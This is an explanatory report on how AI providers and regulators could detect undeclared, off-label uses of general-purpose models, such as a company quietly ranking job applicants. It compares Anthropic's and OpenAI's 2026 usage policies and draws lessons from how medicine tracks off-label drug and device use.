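# Detecting undeclared uses of general-purpose AI models

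## What is an undeclared use of a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) explicitly includes in its definition tasks for which nobody specifically trained the model. An undeclared use is one that the provider (the company that develops the model and makes it available) never presented as one of the model's purposes, and that the customer has not disclosed to the provider. It is also called off-label use, a term borrowed from medicine, where doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition it isn't approved to treat.

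An imaginary parcel company buys access to a language model through a cloud reseller and enters "customer support" on the sign-up form. For eight months the model answers customers' questions about where their packages are. Then the personnel department, which has 1,400 applications for 30 warehouse jobs, asks a developer for help, and by the end of the afternoon the company is using the same account to score applicants from 1 to 10. Nobody reports the new use because it hasn't occurred to anyone that there is somebody to tell, not because they want to hide it.

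Technically, very little changed that afternoon. The company reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works for image services. The customer's software sends a request such as "find all faces in this image", and the provider checks the customer's credentials, runs the model, returns the result and bills for it. With a language model, the customer's software usually also sends a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role and the form of its answers. The developer replaced a system prompt about courteous parcel tracking with one about warehouse work. The company could also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller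 set of examples, such as its own past hiring decisions, but a new paragraph of instructions was enough.

### Who knows what

This case involves a chain of four parties: the provider, the reseller (an intermediary), the parcel company (the deployer, which uses the system in its own work) and the applicant. The provider can see an account, the volume of requests and, depending on the contract, what the requests contain. The reseller knows who pays. The parcel company knows exactly how it uses the scores but not much about how the model behaves on job applications, and the applicant knows only that they were rejected.

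Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each party can see of its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but often nothing beyond that. In one of their examples, a vendor repackages Amazon's facial recognition in exam-proctoring software that it sells to universities. Each organisation in a chain can also add its own system prompt, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), deployers and users will often be unaware of what the others have added.

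Information about a model's risks may also fail to reach the people who need it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this information as siloed within the supplying firms, most likely for commercial confidentiality, so the organisation answerable for the outcome may never receive it. The person affected by the decision is in the worst position. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets rules for customers using its Claude models, requires a deployer to tell an applicant that AI helped produce a decision, but not to name the model or the company behind it. An applicant who suspects that the model is at fault may therefore not know where to complain.

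In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the chain from public records, using more than 13,000 documents to connect about 9,700 organisations. They describe it as more a network than a line, since one company may sell computing power, train models and distribute applications. They also warn that public documents omit private deals, so a parcel company that issues no press release about its reseller account would very probably be missing from the map.

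### Two silences

In the parcel company's case, the provider never said that its model was for ranking job applicants, and the parcel company never said that it was ranking them. These two omissions are easy to confuse.

Providers can hardly avoid leaving some uses undeclared. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, note that developers used to create one model per problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan or detecting cancerous cells in an image. Developers declared a loan model's purpose by building it. The provider of a general-purpose model has to declare its purposes in writing, commonly in the model card, a document published alongside the model whose standard template has a section on intended use.

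Documentation of open-source models is patchy. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) searched 2,347 documents on the code and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face and analysed the 265 relevant ones. Use cases and restrictions on them were one of the three largest themes. But most of the documents only sketched the risks. They gave little advice on reducing those risks, and it was rarely concrete enough to act on.

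IBM's catalogue of AI risks shows how awkward the older vocabulary has become. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, define "improper usage" as using a model for a purpose it was not originally designed for. That works well for a loan model. Apply it to a model designed for almost anything and it catches either everything or nothing. Their separate entry for "incomplete usage definition" is nearer the mark: if nobody has specified how and where a model will operate, it is hard to work out which risks matter. (Whether "intended purpose" still works as a legal test is a separate question.)

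OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to require developers to register their applications. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application for review. Two weeks later, on November 9, it replaced the registration requirement with a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. The changelog entry gives no reason, though scale is an obvious possible one. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) found that AI services typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended to do.

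OpenAI has since gone back to asking customers about some uses. Under the policy in force since November 20, 2026, customers need approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and intermediaries need it to give third parties direct access to its models. A company does not need approval merely because it builds a model into its own application. The parcel company could rank applicants for years without anyone asking about it, so an "undeclared" use is not necessarily a concealed one.

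A use is undeclared in the full sense when the provider has not offered the model for that purpose and the customer has not disclosed the use. Either can happen without the other. If a provider advertises a model for recruitment and a customer using it for that ticks "other" on the form, only the customer has failed to state the use. If a hospital tells its account manager that it plans to sort patients with a model never offered for that purpose, only the provider has not stated it. A use that neither has stated is hard to find because there is no stated purpose to compare it with and no statement from the customer to check.

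### Four kinds of undeclared use

Most undeclared use is probably routine. For example, staff at the parcel company translate a leaflet about lifting heavy boxes or tidy up the minutes of a meeting. Usage policies, the provider's contractual rules for customers, allow this without conditions. An investigator needs only enough evidence to set such cases aside, but must be able to gather it with little effort because there are so many of them.

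Ranking the applicants is also allowed, under conditions that the company may not be meeting. Anthropic counts "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as high-risk. It requires a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation to meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and it requires that applicants be told AI was involved. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in employment without human review. Proving that the company ranked people with a model therefore doesn't prove a breach. Someone also has to find out whether a recruiter opened the application after the score arrived, how often she overruled the model, and what the rejection letter disclosed. Hardly any of this information passes through the API. The deployer has most of it, and the applicant has the letter.

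Now suppose the company's security office feeds drivers' messages and phone locations into the model to find out who is organising a union. Anthropic prohibits tracking people through their location, communications or associations without their consent. Careful human review would not make this use permissible, so evidence of the use itself is most of what an investigator needs, and the provider's own records might supply it. The investigator must also show the purpose of the tracking, that the people tracked did not consent, and that the provider did not permit the use. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants specific partners exceptions case by case, but an outsider usually cannot see the contracts.

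The remaining kind of undeclared use is lawful and allowed, but the provider hasn't tested it. For example, a depot manager has the model condense shift notes that workers dictate in a mixture of Polish, English and warehouse slang. The concern is whether the summaries are any good, and the provider's published test results may have little bearing on that. Bagehorn and colleagues call testing "unrepresentative" when the test inputs do not match those expected in deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that developers may not anticipate every application and that new tools or instructions can change what a system can do, so evaluation has to follow the actual deployment. The stakes matter as well as the error rate. In an example from Piorkowski and colleagues, a rate of false summaries that is tolerable for film reviews may be alarming for legal contracts. The useful evidence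 is a measured error rate on the depot's own notes, rather than proof that the manager used the model.

These kinds overlap, since a ranking tool can be both subject to conditions and untested. A use can also move from one kind to another without any change to the software. In an earlier *Usage policy update*, Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. A tool that showed its ranking of applicants only to recruiters was arguably exempt. The current wording applies to anyone who uses the products to make such a recommendation. An investigator therefore needs to know when a use took place as well as what it was.

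### Where the wrong lies

Malicious requests pose a different problem. When someone asks a model for code to break into a hospital's network, the harmful purpose is evident in the text. Providers can look for such text with a classifier, a program that assigns a request, conversation or account to a category, such as "possible cyberattack". The parcel company's request, however, contains a job description, an application and a polite instruction. The person who wrote it isn't trying to attack anyone and may not be breaking any rule. Javadi and colleagues noted early on that the same object recognition service might help one customer run a warehouse and another carry out video surveillance. They proposed that providers watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, but stressed that such patterns would often indicate only possible misuse.

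Two instructions to a model might both ask for a four-sentence summary of a job application, with reference to the job description, and differ only in that one also asks for a score out of ten. Piorkowski and colleagues distinguish a task, which is the approach taken (such as document summarisation), from a use, which is the specific problem somebody wants solved. A reader of the traffic sees the task and has to guess the use, but the rules depend on the use. Anthropic's high-risk requirements cover ranking but exclude internal summarisation that is not itself the final recommendation.

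That line may not be clean in practice. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés, changing only the applicant's name, which signalled one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences of fact and a fourth on how well the person fitted the job. The facts stayed largely stable, but the wording of the assessment shifted slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes and more in the open models. When a language model made simulated hiring judgments from the summaries, those shifts made its judgments unstable without consistently disadvantaging any one group, a pattern that an ordinary fairness audit could miss.

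The models were small, newer systems have since overtaken them, and the judge was a machine. Limited evidence from people points the same way. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) reports that six human-resources professionals, shown pairs of résumé summaries without the originals, generally had distinct preferences between them. When a recruiter reads forty summaries and opens six applications, the model's phrasing has influenced which six, even though the model never ranked the applicants.

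So when a use is wrong, the reason is often what people do with the output. Anthropic's exclusion is still defensible, because without it a routine internal note about an applicant might need a qualified reviewer. But the exclusion makes the difference between an ordinary use and a high-risk one depend on what happens in the recruiter's office, which the provider cannot see.

### Why hiring, triage and surveillance recur

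Hiring, triage (sorting patients by urgency) and surveillance come up constantly in discussions of undeclared use. A general-purpose model can process job applications, descriptions of symptoms or intercepted messages with just a new system prompt. The results can keep someone from getting a job or delay urgent treatment, and the person affected rarely sees the system being used.

Laws and company policies also set rules for these uses. New York City's Local Law 144, as Piorkowski and colleagues summarise it, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates, while the EU's AI Act imposes requirements on high-risk uses in law enforcement. Anthropic applies the same conditions to setting triage priority as to ranking candidates, and bans surveillance of people without their consent. In hiring and triage, then, an investigator mostly lacks a record of what staff did with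 the model's answer. In surveillance, the investigator more often doesn't know who was watching, for what purpose, and whether the people watched had consented.

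## Which uses do AI companies restrict or forbid?

Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's on November 20. Both forbid most monitoring of people without their consent. They also let customers use a model in hiring and medical decisions if a human stays involved, but they differ on what that human has to do and on whether anyone has to tell the applicant or patient that a model was used.

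### How Anthropic organises its rules

Anthropic divides its policy into three parts. The universal usage standards, which include the ban on surveillance, are prohibitions that apply to every user and purpose. The high-risk use case requirements attach conditions to uses that Anthropic permits, such as ranking job applicants. The additional use case guidelines mostly cover particular kinds of product. For example, a chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI, and a company that builds an agent (a system that takes actions itself, through a browser or other software) is responsible for what the agent does. Cornelißen (2026) points out to German developers in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a customer therefore can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own initiative.

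The policy covers people who use Anthropic's apps, developers who use its API, customers who buy access through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and the end users of products built on Claude. If the parcel company uses Claude, it has to follow the policy even though it bought access from a reseller and has never dealt with Anthropic.

Anthropic's high-risk requirements are human review and disclosure. They apply to anyone who uses the model for a recommendation in one of 11 areas, whether as advice to an individual or as the basis for a decision. Anthropic defines a qualified reviewer as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the result.

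Anthropic doesn't say how a software vendor and an employer that buys its ranking tool should divide these duties. Both are users under the policy, but only the employer is likely to have a recruiter who can review the scores, or to know what applicants were told in the rejection letter.

### The rules on hiring, medicine and surveillance

| | Anthropic, from November 12, 2026 | OpenAI, from November 20, 2026 |
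|---|---|---|
| Employment | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure. Covers screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates; hiring; promotion and demotion; shifts, hours and pay; evaluating, disciplining or dismissing workers. | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", employment included. No inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. |
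| Medicine | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure. Covers diagnosis; treatment and dose; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results; triage and waiting-list priority; eligibility for care. | The same ban on automation without human review. Tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence need "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". |
| Surveillance | No tracking of a person without consent through location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, whether live or from stored data. No building of tools for this. | No monitoring or profiling of people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. No real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Law enforcement and intelligence uses need approval. |

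Anthropic's employment rule applies once the model makes a recommendation, while OpenAI's applies once a customer automates an action. Suppose the parcel company's model scores 1,400 applicants and a recruiter clicks once to reject the bottom 1,200. Under Anthropic's rule, that click can hardly count as meaningful review, and the company would also have to tell all 1,200 that AI was involved. OpenAI's policy doesn't define "human review", so the company could at least argue that the click was enough. The policy also doesn't require the company to tell the applicants about the AI.

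OpenAI is stricter in another respect, as it says customers may never use its services to evaluate or classify people by their "social behavior" or "personal traits". Ranking applicants by forklift experience requires human review, but scoring their conscientiousness from the tone of a cover letter looks forbidden even if a recruiter carefully checks the scores. OpenAI doesn't define a personal trait, so it's unclear whether the ban covers qualities like reliability, which many ordinary job descriptions include.

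Anthropic treats access to medical care as a separate area, so a hospital that uses Claude to order the waiting list for a scan has to meet the conditions even if the model never diagnoses anybody. Where the law permits, the hospital can grant a patient a place in a care programme without prior human review, because the decision is wholly favourable to the patient. This exception doesn't cover conditional approvals. Anthropic makes no such exception for employment, so a recruiter has to review the applicants the model recommends as well as those it rejects.

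OpenAI has also changed its rule on licensed advice. The October 2025 wording, quoted by the legal blog Practice Source, prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The current rule applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. Read literally, it covers a company that sells a symptom checker but not a patient who asks ChatGPT about a rash.

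Anthropic's rules on employment and surveillance can both apply to a single product. Anthropic permits customers to evaluate a worker's behaviour, under the high-risk conditions, but prohibits them from tracking a person's communications without consent. A tool that rates delivery drivers by reading their messages falls under both rules. Anthropic prohibits it unless the drivers have agreed to it, and even then the company needs a qualified reviewer and a notice. Anthropic allows aggregated or anonymised analysis, so the company could still study which routes produce the most complaints.

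### What the October 2026 update changed

Anthropic published the new text on October 8, five weeks before it took effect. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The main reasons it gives for them are that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work and that Anthropic had seen new patterns of misuse over the previous year, including in surveillance. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) likewise describes the changes to OpenAI's requirements for high-stakes uses as a clarification.

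Anthropic's surveillance rules now put more emphasis on data that a customer has already collected. According to Cornelißen, the ban applies to companies that go through old logs or chat histories to track individuals, as well as to those that track them live. It also covers building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance.

The update mainly makes the boundaries for health and finance more precise. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new policy with the one from September 2025 and found that 11 named areas had replaced seven broad categories. Finance now means a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold particular investments, or advice on a person's own taxes, while credit and insurance have separate entries. The medical entry expressly includes mental health. General explanations of how a treatment or investment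 works don't trigger the conditions, and neither does education about sleep or exercise.

Cornelißen reports Anthropic's position that the obligations themselves have not changed. Deployers already owed human review and disclosure, but the new text no longer contains the limit to consumer-facing outputs that Anthropic set in 2025, so some employers may owe them for the first time.

According to Rijo, Anthropic also dropped its ban on personalised campaign targeting based on individual profiles at the same time, and removed automatically generated content for publication from its high-risk list. A political consultant who used Claude to tailor messages to individual voters without disclosing it would have broken the policy on November 11, but probably not on November 12 if the messages were honest.

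### What a provider would have to see

Some rules prohibit uses for which a provider can find most of the evidence in the customer's request. For example, someone might paste in a woman's name, two old addresses and her running club's timetable, and ask the model where she is likely to be on Thursday evening. Other examples include instructions to infer a caller's emotions, sort faces by race or recommend whether the police should arrest someone.

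Even so, the text of a request is rarely enough to show whether a use is allowed. Anthropic bans dossiers compiled to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the target, with an exception for journalism. A reporter checking a company director's past and a stalker with a grudge against him could send much the same request. Consent is also hard to verify. If a customer writes in the system prompt that every driver has agreed to monitoring, the provider has no signed forms to check the claim against.

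The October wording also covers tracking from stored data, so the provider needn't work out whether a list of phone locations is live or six months old. Violations of the ban on building surveillance tools are harder to detect. A provider may see an engineer use its model to write a tracking program, but if the finished program runs without the model, the provider won't see it being used.

In hiring, the provider may see 1,400 applications go in and 1,400 scores come out, which is good evidence that the high-risk conditions apply. But it may not see the review or the notice to applicants, which can take place in an office, on paper or in software that isn't connected to the provider's systems. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require the customer to keep or submit a record of the review. In a hospital, the provider might also need to know whether the reviewer was licensed.

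Providers could detect some of these breaches when customers use agents. If an agent scores a job application and tells an email program to send a rejection two seconds later, the provider's records may show both steps, with hardly any time in between for a recruiter to read anything. That would be strong evidence of a breach of either company's rule, but not conclusive, because the customer's software might hold the email until a recruiter approves it, and the provider would see the same two steps.

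A few rules depend more on who the customer is than on what the requests contain. OpenAI knows which law enforcement customers it has approved, so it can compare that list with its accounts. This should work well for a police department that signs up under its own name, but it works badly for a contractor who uses an ordinary business account and passes the results to the police.

The exclusions also make it harder to tell whether a use is restricted. Anthropic exempts a customer who applies a fixed rule "where the model exercises no judgment about the individual". An instruction to reject everyone without a forklift licence probably qualifies, and a provider could see this from the prompt. But a provider can't tell from the prompt whether the exemption for internal summaries applies, because that depends on what the recruiter does with the summary.

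Anthropic has given itself more freedom to act on incomplete evidence. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy allowed penalties if Anthropic learned of a violation, whereas the new one allows them if it suspects one. Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. These changes probably matter most for duties that customers carry out away from the model. Anthropic will seldom learn that no recruiter read an application, but it could suspect this from the volume of traffic and ask the customer. That suspicion could be wrong, because an employer with ten conscientious reviewers may produce the same traffic as one with none.

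Anthropic's products can automatically block some outputs in real time, but the company says that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. It names two programmes for customers who need adjusted safeguards, covering cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for recruitment or triage.

### Enforcement since 2024

The best industry-wide evidence on these policies is now more than two years old. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the binding use restrictions of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Klyman read each document line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, and recorded which ones each developer explicitly named. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies, medical advice in eight and surveillance in seven. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, compared with 46 for OpenAI.

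These counts measure how the policies are worded, not how strict they are. Klyman notes that all 30 policies also banned illegal content, which covers much that the lists leave out. The figures for Anthropic also predate the current structure of its policy. Until June 2024, Anthropic had separate lists of prohibited uses and prohibited business cases, which it then merged into its universal standards (Anthropic, *Updating our usage policy*, 2024).

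As of 2024, Google, Microsoft and Meta had very different approaches to restricting use. Google prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". Meta wrote its restrictions into the licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Microsoft released its small open-weight model Phi-2 with no use policy. The model card listed "direct adoption for production tasks without evaluation" as out of scope, but a model card is not an enforceable contract. Companies often rewrite their policies and licences, so the 2024 wording is no guide to today's.

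Developers of open-weight models named more prohibited uses on average than other developers, 24.5 against 20. One explanation Klyman offers is that a developer has less to lose from a ban it can't enforce against individual users anyway. Developers have few ways to monitor what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. The licences also depended on copyright protecting models, and it was unclear whether it did.

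Amazon's cloud service, an intermediary, would have needed to enforce several substantially different sets of rules. It distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon itself, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. Klyman found little evidence that intermediaries were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies.

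Klyman reviewed what 14 developers disclosed about enforcement in their transparency reports. Ten gave some high-level details, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which could mean that it had found no violations or that it had hardly looked for them.

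Klyman also argues that a policy can influence behaviour without much enforcement, because most users have no interest in prohibited content and companies tend to comply to avoid the legal risk of breaking a contract. This is plausible for a large employer whose lawyers read the terms, but less so for the parcel company, where a developer set up the ranking in an afternoon and may never have opened the policy.

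Some things have improved since. OpenAI's policy now includes a right of appeal, and OpenAI reviews intermediaries before they can give others direct access to its models. Anthropic has published reports on misuse it has found, including surveillance, and occasionally a figure. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% of US conversations contained requests that broke its election rules, which would be roughly five conversations in a sample of that size. Klyman had seen little sign that companies would share numbers about enforcement, and this figure is still a rate of forbidden requests, not a count of penalties. It also comes from the consumer app, so it wouldn't include a company that ranks applicants through the API.

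## How does medicine find off-label use, and what carries over?

Medicine has dealt with off-label use for much longer than AI providers have dealt with undeclared uses. Regulators have written rules on what manufacturers may promote and what they must look for. Researchers have also estimated how often doctors prescribe off-label and how often it harms patients. Those estimates relied on records that linked each drug to the doctor's reason for prescribing it, but an AI provider's logs don't normally contain an equivalent.

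### What American doctors and manufacturers may do

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve it for particular uses, which are listed on the label. Many medical devices go through a similar review. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains that doctors can still legally prescribe an approved drug for any patient and any purpose, including one not on the label. It cites the Supreme Court's view that such off-label use is "an accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating products without interfering directly in medical practice.

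Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe off-label. Many drugs have never been tested on children, so a paediatrician who kept to the labels would have little to prescribe. Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) adds that a doctor may want to avoid an interaction with another drug, or may already have tried the approved drugs. Manufacturers also have little incentive to pay for the studies needed to add a use to the label.

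The manufacturer has less freedom than the doctor, because it may not promote the unapproved use directly. However, FDA guidance describes some communications that the agency doesn't intend to object to, including some distribution of journal articles about off-label uses. The agency argued in the Federal Register (2021) that requiring review of each use gives companies a reason to produce reliable evidence before they sell a product for that use. Some commenters objected that the First Amendment protects truthful promotion, citing a 2012 appeals court decision, *United States v. Caronia*. The FDA answered that the same court had since confirmed that the government may use promotional statements as evidence of how a company intends its product to be used.

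American medical law therefore restricts the seller and mostly leaves use to the user's judgment. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, the seller instead writes rules that the customer has to follow.

### How the FDA infers an intended use

A company can't escape regulation by leaving a use off the label. Under the device regulation, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), a product's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. A parallel regulation covers drugs.

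The cases that the FDA cites in the Federal Register show how far this can go. In 2001, in a case about people accused of selling balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, a court reasoned that the lack of labels might even strengthen the case against them, since buyers could tell all they needed to know from the setting. Staff at a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, were guilty of distributing misbranded drugs when they sold synthetic marijuana as incense, even though it was marked "not for human consumption". A glove manufacturer denied that its gloves were for medical procedures, but the court decided that they were medical devices. The manufacturer's only customer was the US government, which bought the gloves solely for medical use.

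An investigator could look at an AI provider's customer list in the same way, but it would be much weaker evidence, because a hospital might use a language model only to write letters.

Design is also weaker evidence for a general-purpose model. The FDA gives the example of a company that sells a stent for one purpose but makes it in a size that suits another. Some commenters worried that counting design as evidence would discourage products with several uses. The FDA disagreed, and pointed to software in which the manufacturer locks a function the agency hasn't reviewed and must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. A language model has no separate ranking function for a provider to lock.

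How the FDA treats a manufacturer's knowledge of off-label use matters most for detection. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the regulation's former wording. It required a manufacturer to provide adequate labelling for an off-label use if the manufacturer knew people would use its device that way, or knew facts that should have alerted it. Read literally, this could have made a company responsible for off-label use merely because it had heard about it.

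The FDA proposed removing the sentence in 2015. Its 2017 final rule never took effect, and a replacement came into force on September 1, 2021. The FDA now doesn't treat a firm as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use an authorised device that way. Commenters asked the agency to delete "solely" because it implies that knowledge can still count alongside other evidence, and the FDA kept the word for that reason. If a manufacturer knows that surgeons put its stent in leg arteries, and then starts producing a size that fits only leg arteries, it can hardly rely on the exception.

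A manufacturer can also send doctors safety warnings about an off-label use without the FDA treating those warnings as evidence that it intends the use. It can therefore learn about the use and try to make it safer without making it an intended use of the product. Under the old sentence, a cautious lawyer might have advised the company not to look for off-label uses. An AI provider would be similarly tempted not to monitor how its model is used if a regulator treated every use the provider found as intended.

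The exception would not help most AI providers as it stands, since it covers only products that companies already legally market for at least one medical use. Suppose a provider with no medical authorisation for its model learns that a hospital is using it for triage. The FDA could weigh that knowledge with everything else, although the knowledge wouldn't automatically settle the matter. (The agency has separate guidance on software that supports clinical decisions.)

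If a distributor intends a product for different uses from those its supplier intended, the regulation also requires the distributor to provide labelling for the new uses. Applied to AI, this would make a software firm that sells a general-purpose model as a triage tool responsible for stating that purpose. It wouldn't apply to the parcel company, which uses the model itself and doesn't sell it.

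### The European duty to look

The American exception limits what a regulator can infer from a manufacturer's knowledge of off-label use, whereas the European Union requires device manufacturers to seek that knowledge. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs a plan for post-market clinical follow-up, which means collecting clinical data on a device after it goes on sale. Under Annex XIV, one of the plan's aims is to find out whether people systematically misuse the device or use it off-label, so that the manufacturer can check whether the intended purpose is correct.

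The regulation doesn't define misuse or off-label use, but Team-NB's *Data generated from ‘Off-Label’ Use of a device* (2022) offers an interpretation. Team-NB is an association of notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before manufacturers can sell them in the EU. Its paper isn't law, but it comes from the people who review manufacturers' files.

Suppose a company sells a skin patch for monitoring adults' heart rhythm after surgery. Its follow-up plan requires it to search the medical literature, and it finds several reports of hospitals using the patch on children. This is off-label use because the approved instructions cover only adults. The company then has to decide whether the use is systematic, which Team-NB takes to mean repeated or continuous. If a single doctor tried the patch on one child because no approved product would fit, that would not count as systematic.

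If children's wards use the patch regularly, the company records this in its follow-up report and considers how it affects the device's risks. It also includes the data in its clinical evaluation, whether favourable or not. It should act to reduce the misuse, but also ask whether doctors need a children's patch.

If they do, the company can't add children to the instructions based on the reports alone. Doctors usually collect off-label data without a study protocol, and Team-NB gives such data roughly the same weight as individual case studies. The company may therefore have to run a clinical investigation, under the same rules that apply to a device that isn't yet on the market. If a condition is too rare for a proper study, the company can ask a national authority for an exemption from the normal assessment.

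The best feature of this procedure is that a company that finds an off-label use then either discourages it or tests it. But Team-NB concedes that manufacturers struggle to predict misuse and can't supervise every device, and it gives no figures on how much off-label use they discover. A literature search also finds only what doctors choose to publish. Doctors may well write up unusual cases, but the parcel company's personnel department has no journal where it could report its use of a model.

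The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the device regulation to simplify it and make it less burdensome.

Team-NB's test of whether a use is systematic would be useful for AI, because it separates an employee who once pasted a CV into a chatbot from a company that uses one to score every applicant. Checking whether the intended purpose is correct is harder to apply to AI, because it only works if the provider has stated a purpose specific enough to be wrong.

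### How researchers counted off-label use

The best-known American estimate comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They examined how doctors in 2001 prescribed 160 common drugs, the 100 most used and 60 others picked at random. They estimated that 21% of use, or about 150 million drug mentions that year, was off-label. Of this off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support. The epilepsy drug gabapentin had the highest off-label share, at 83%.

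These figures come from a commercial survey in which, according to Dartmouth Medical School, 3,500 doctors reported on their patients during two consecutive workdays every quarter. The data covered 403,957 encounters. *Off-Label Prescribing of Psychotropic Medication, 2005–2013* explains that each doctor kept a confidential logbook that matched every drug to a diagnosis. The researchers could then compare each pair with the FDA's approved uses and with a reference work that grades the evidence for other uses. A count of pharmacy sales couldn't have produced these figures, because it doesn't show whether a patient takes gabapentin for epilepsy or chronic pain.

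The logbook has its own weaknesses. It records what doctors recommended, and some patients never collect the drug. A doctor may also link one recommendation to several diagnoses. But *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* gives a similar, more recent estimate. In its data from 2016 to 2021, 25% of prescription uses among Americans living outside institutions were off-label.

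Doctors prescribe some drugs mostly for uses that aren't on the label. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates from a national survey that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million trazodone prescriptions filled in 2019 were off-label.

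None of this shows whether patients were harmed. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions from 2005 to 2009. Follow-up for each drug ended when the patient stopped taking it, or in December 2010 at the latest. MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* (2015) reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label. The rates below are per 10,000 months of treatment, and the hazard ratios compare each group with on-label use after adjusting for other differences between the drugs and patients.

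| Use | Adverse events per 10,000 months | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 (reference) |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

Adverse events were 44% more frequent in off-label use than in on-label use, but most of the excess came from uses without strong evidence. For well-supported off-label uses, the results are compatible with either no extra risk or a moderate increase. The study was observational, and patients who receive unusual prescriptions may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Still, it suggests that a lack of strong evidence is more dangerous than off-label use itself. If AI is similar, an investigator who discovers an undeclared use should find out whether anybody has tested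 it before assuming that it does harm.

The study depended on an experimental electronic health record. Doctors had to enter a reason whenever they prescribed a new drug or stopped one, according to Eguale's doctoral thesis, *Novel use of electronic health record (EHR)* (2012). In the study, an adverse event meant that a doctor had stopped a drug because of an adverse or allergic reaction.

Eguale checked these records against medical charts with the help of the prescribing doctors. The system had captured 98.5% of the reasons for treatment, and 97% of those it recorded were correct. It captured only 67% of the occasions when a doctor stopped a drug or changed the dose. It would also have missed reactions that patients never mentioned or that sent them straight to a hospital.

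Eguale and colleagues also found more adverse events among patients with greater continuity of care. The thesis suggests that a doctor who sees a patient regularly has more chances to notice a reaction. The same bias could affect AI, because a hospital that carefully checks a model's answers would probably report more errors than one that doesn't check them.

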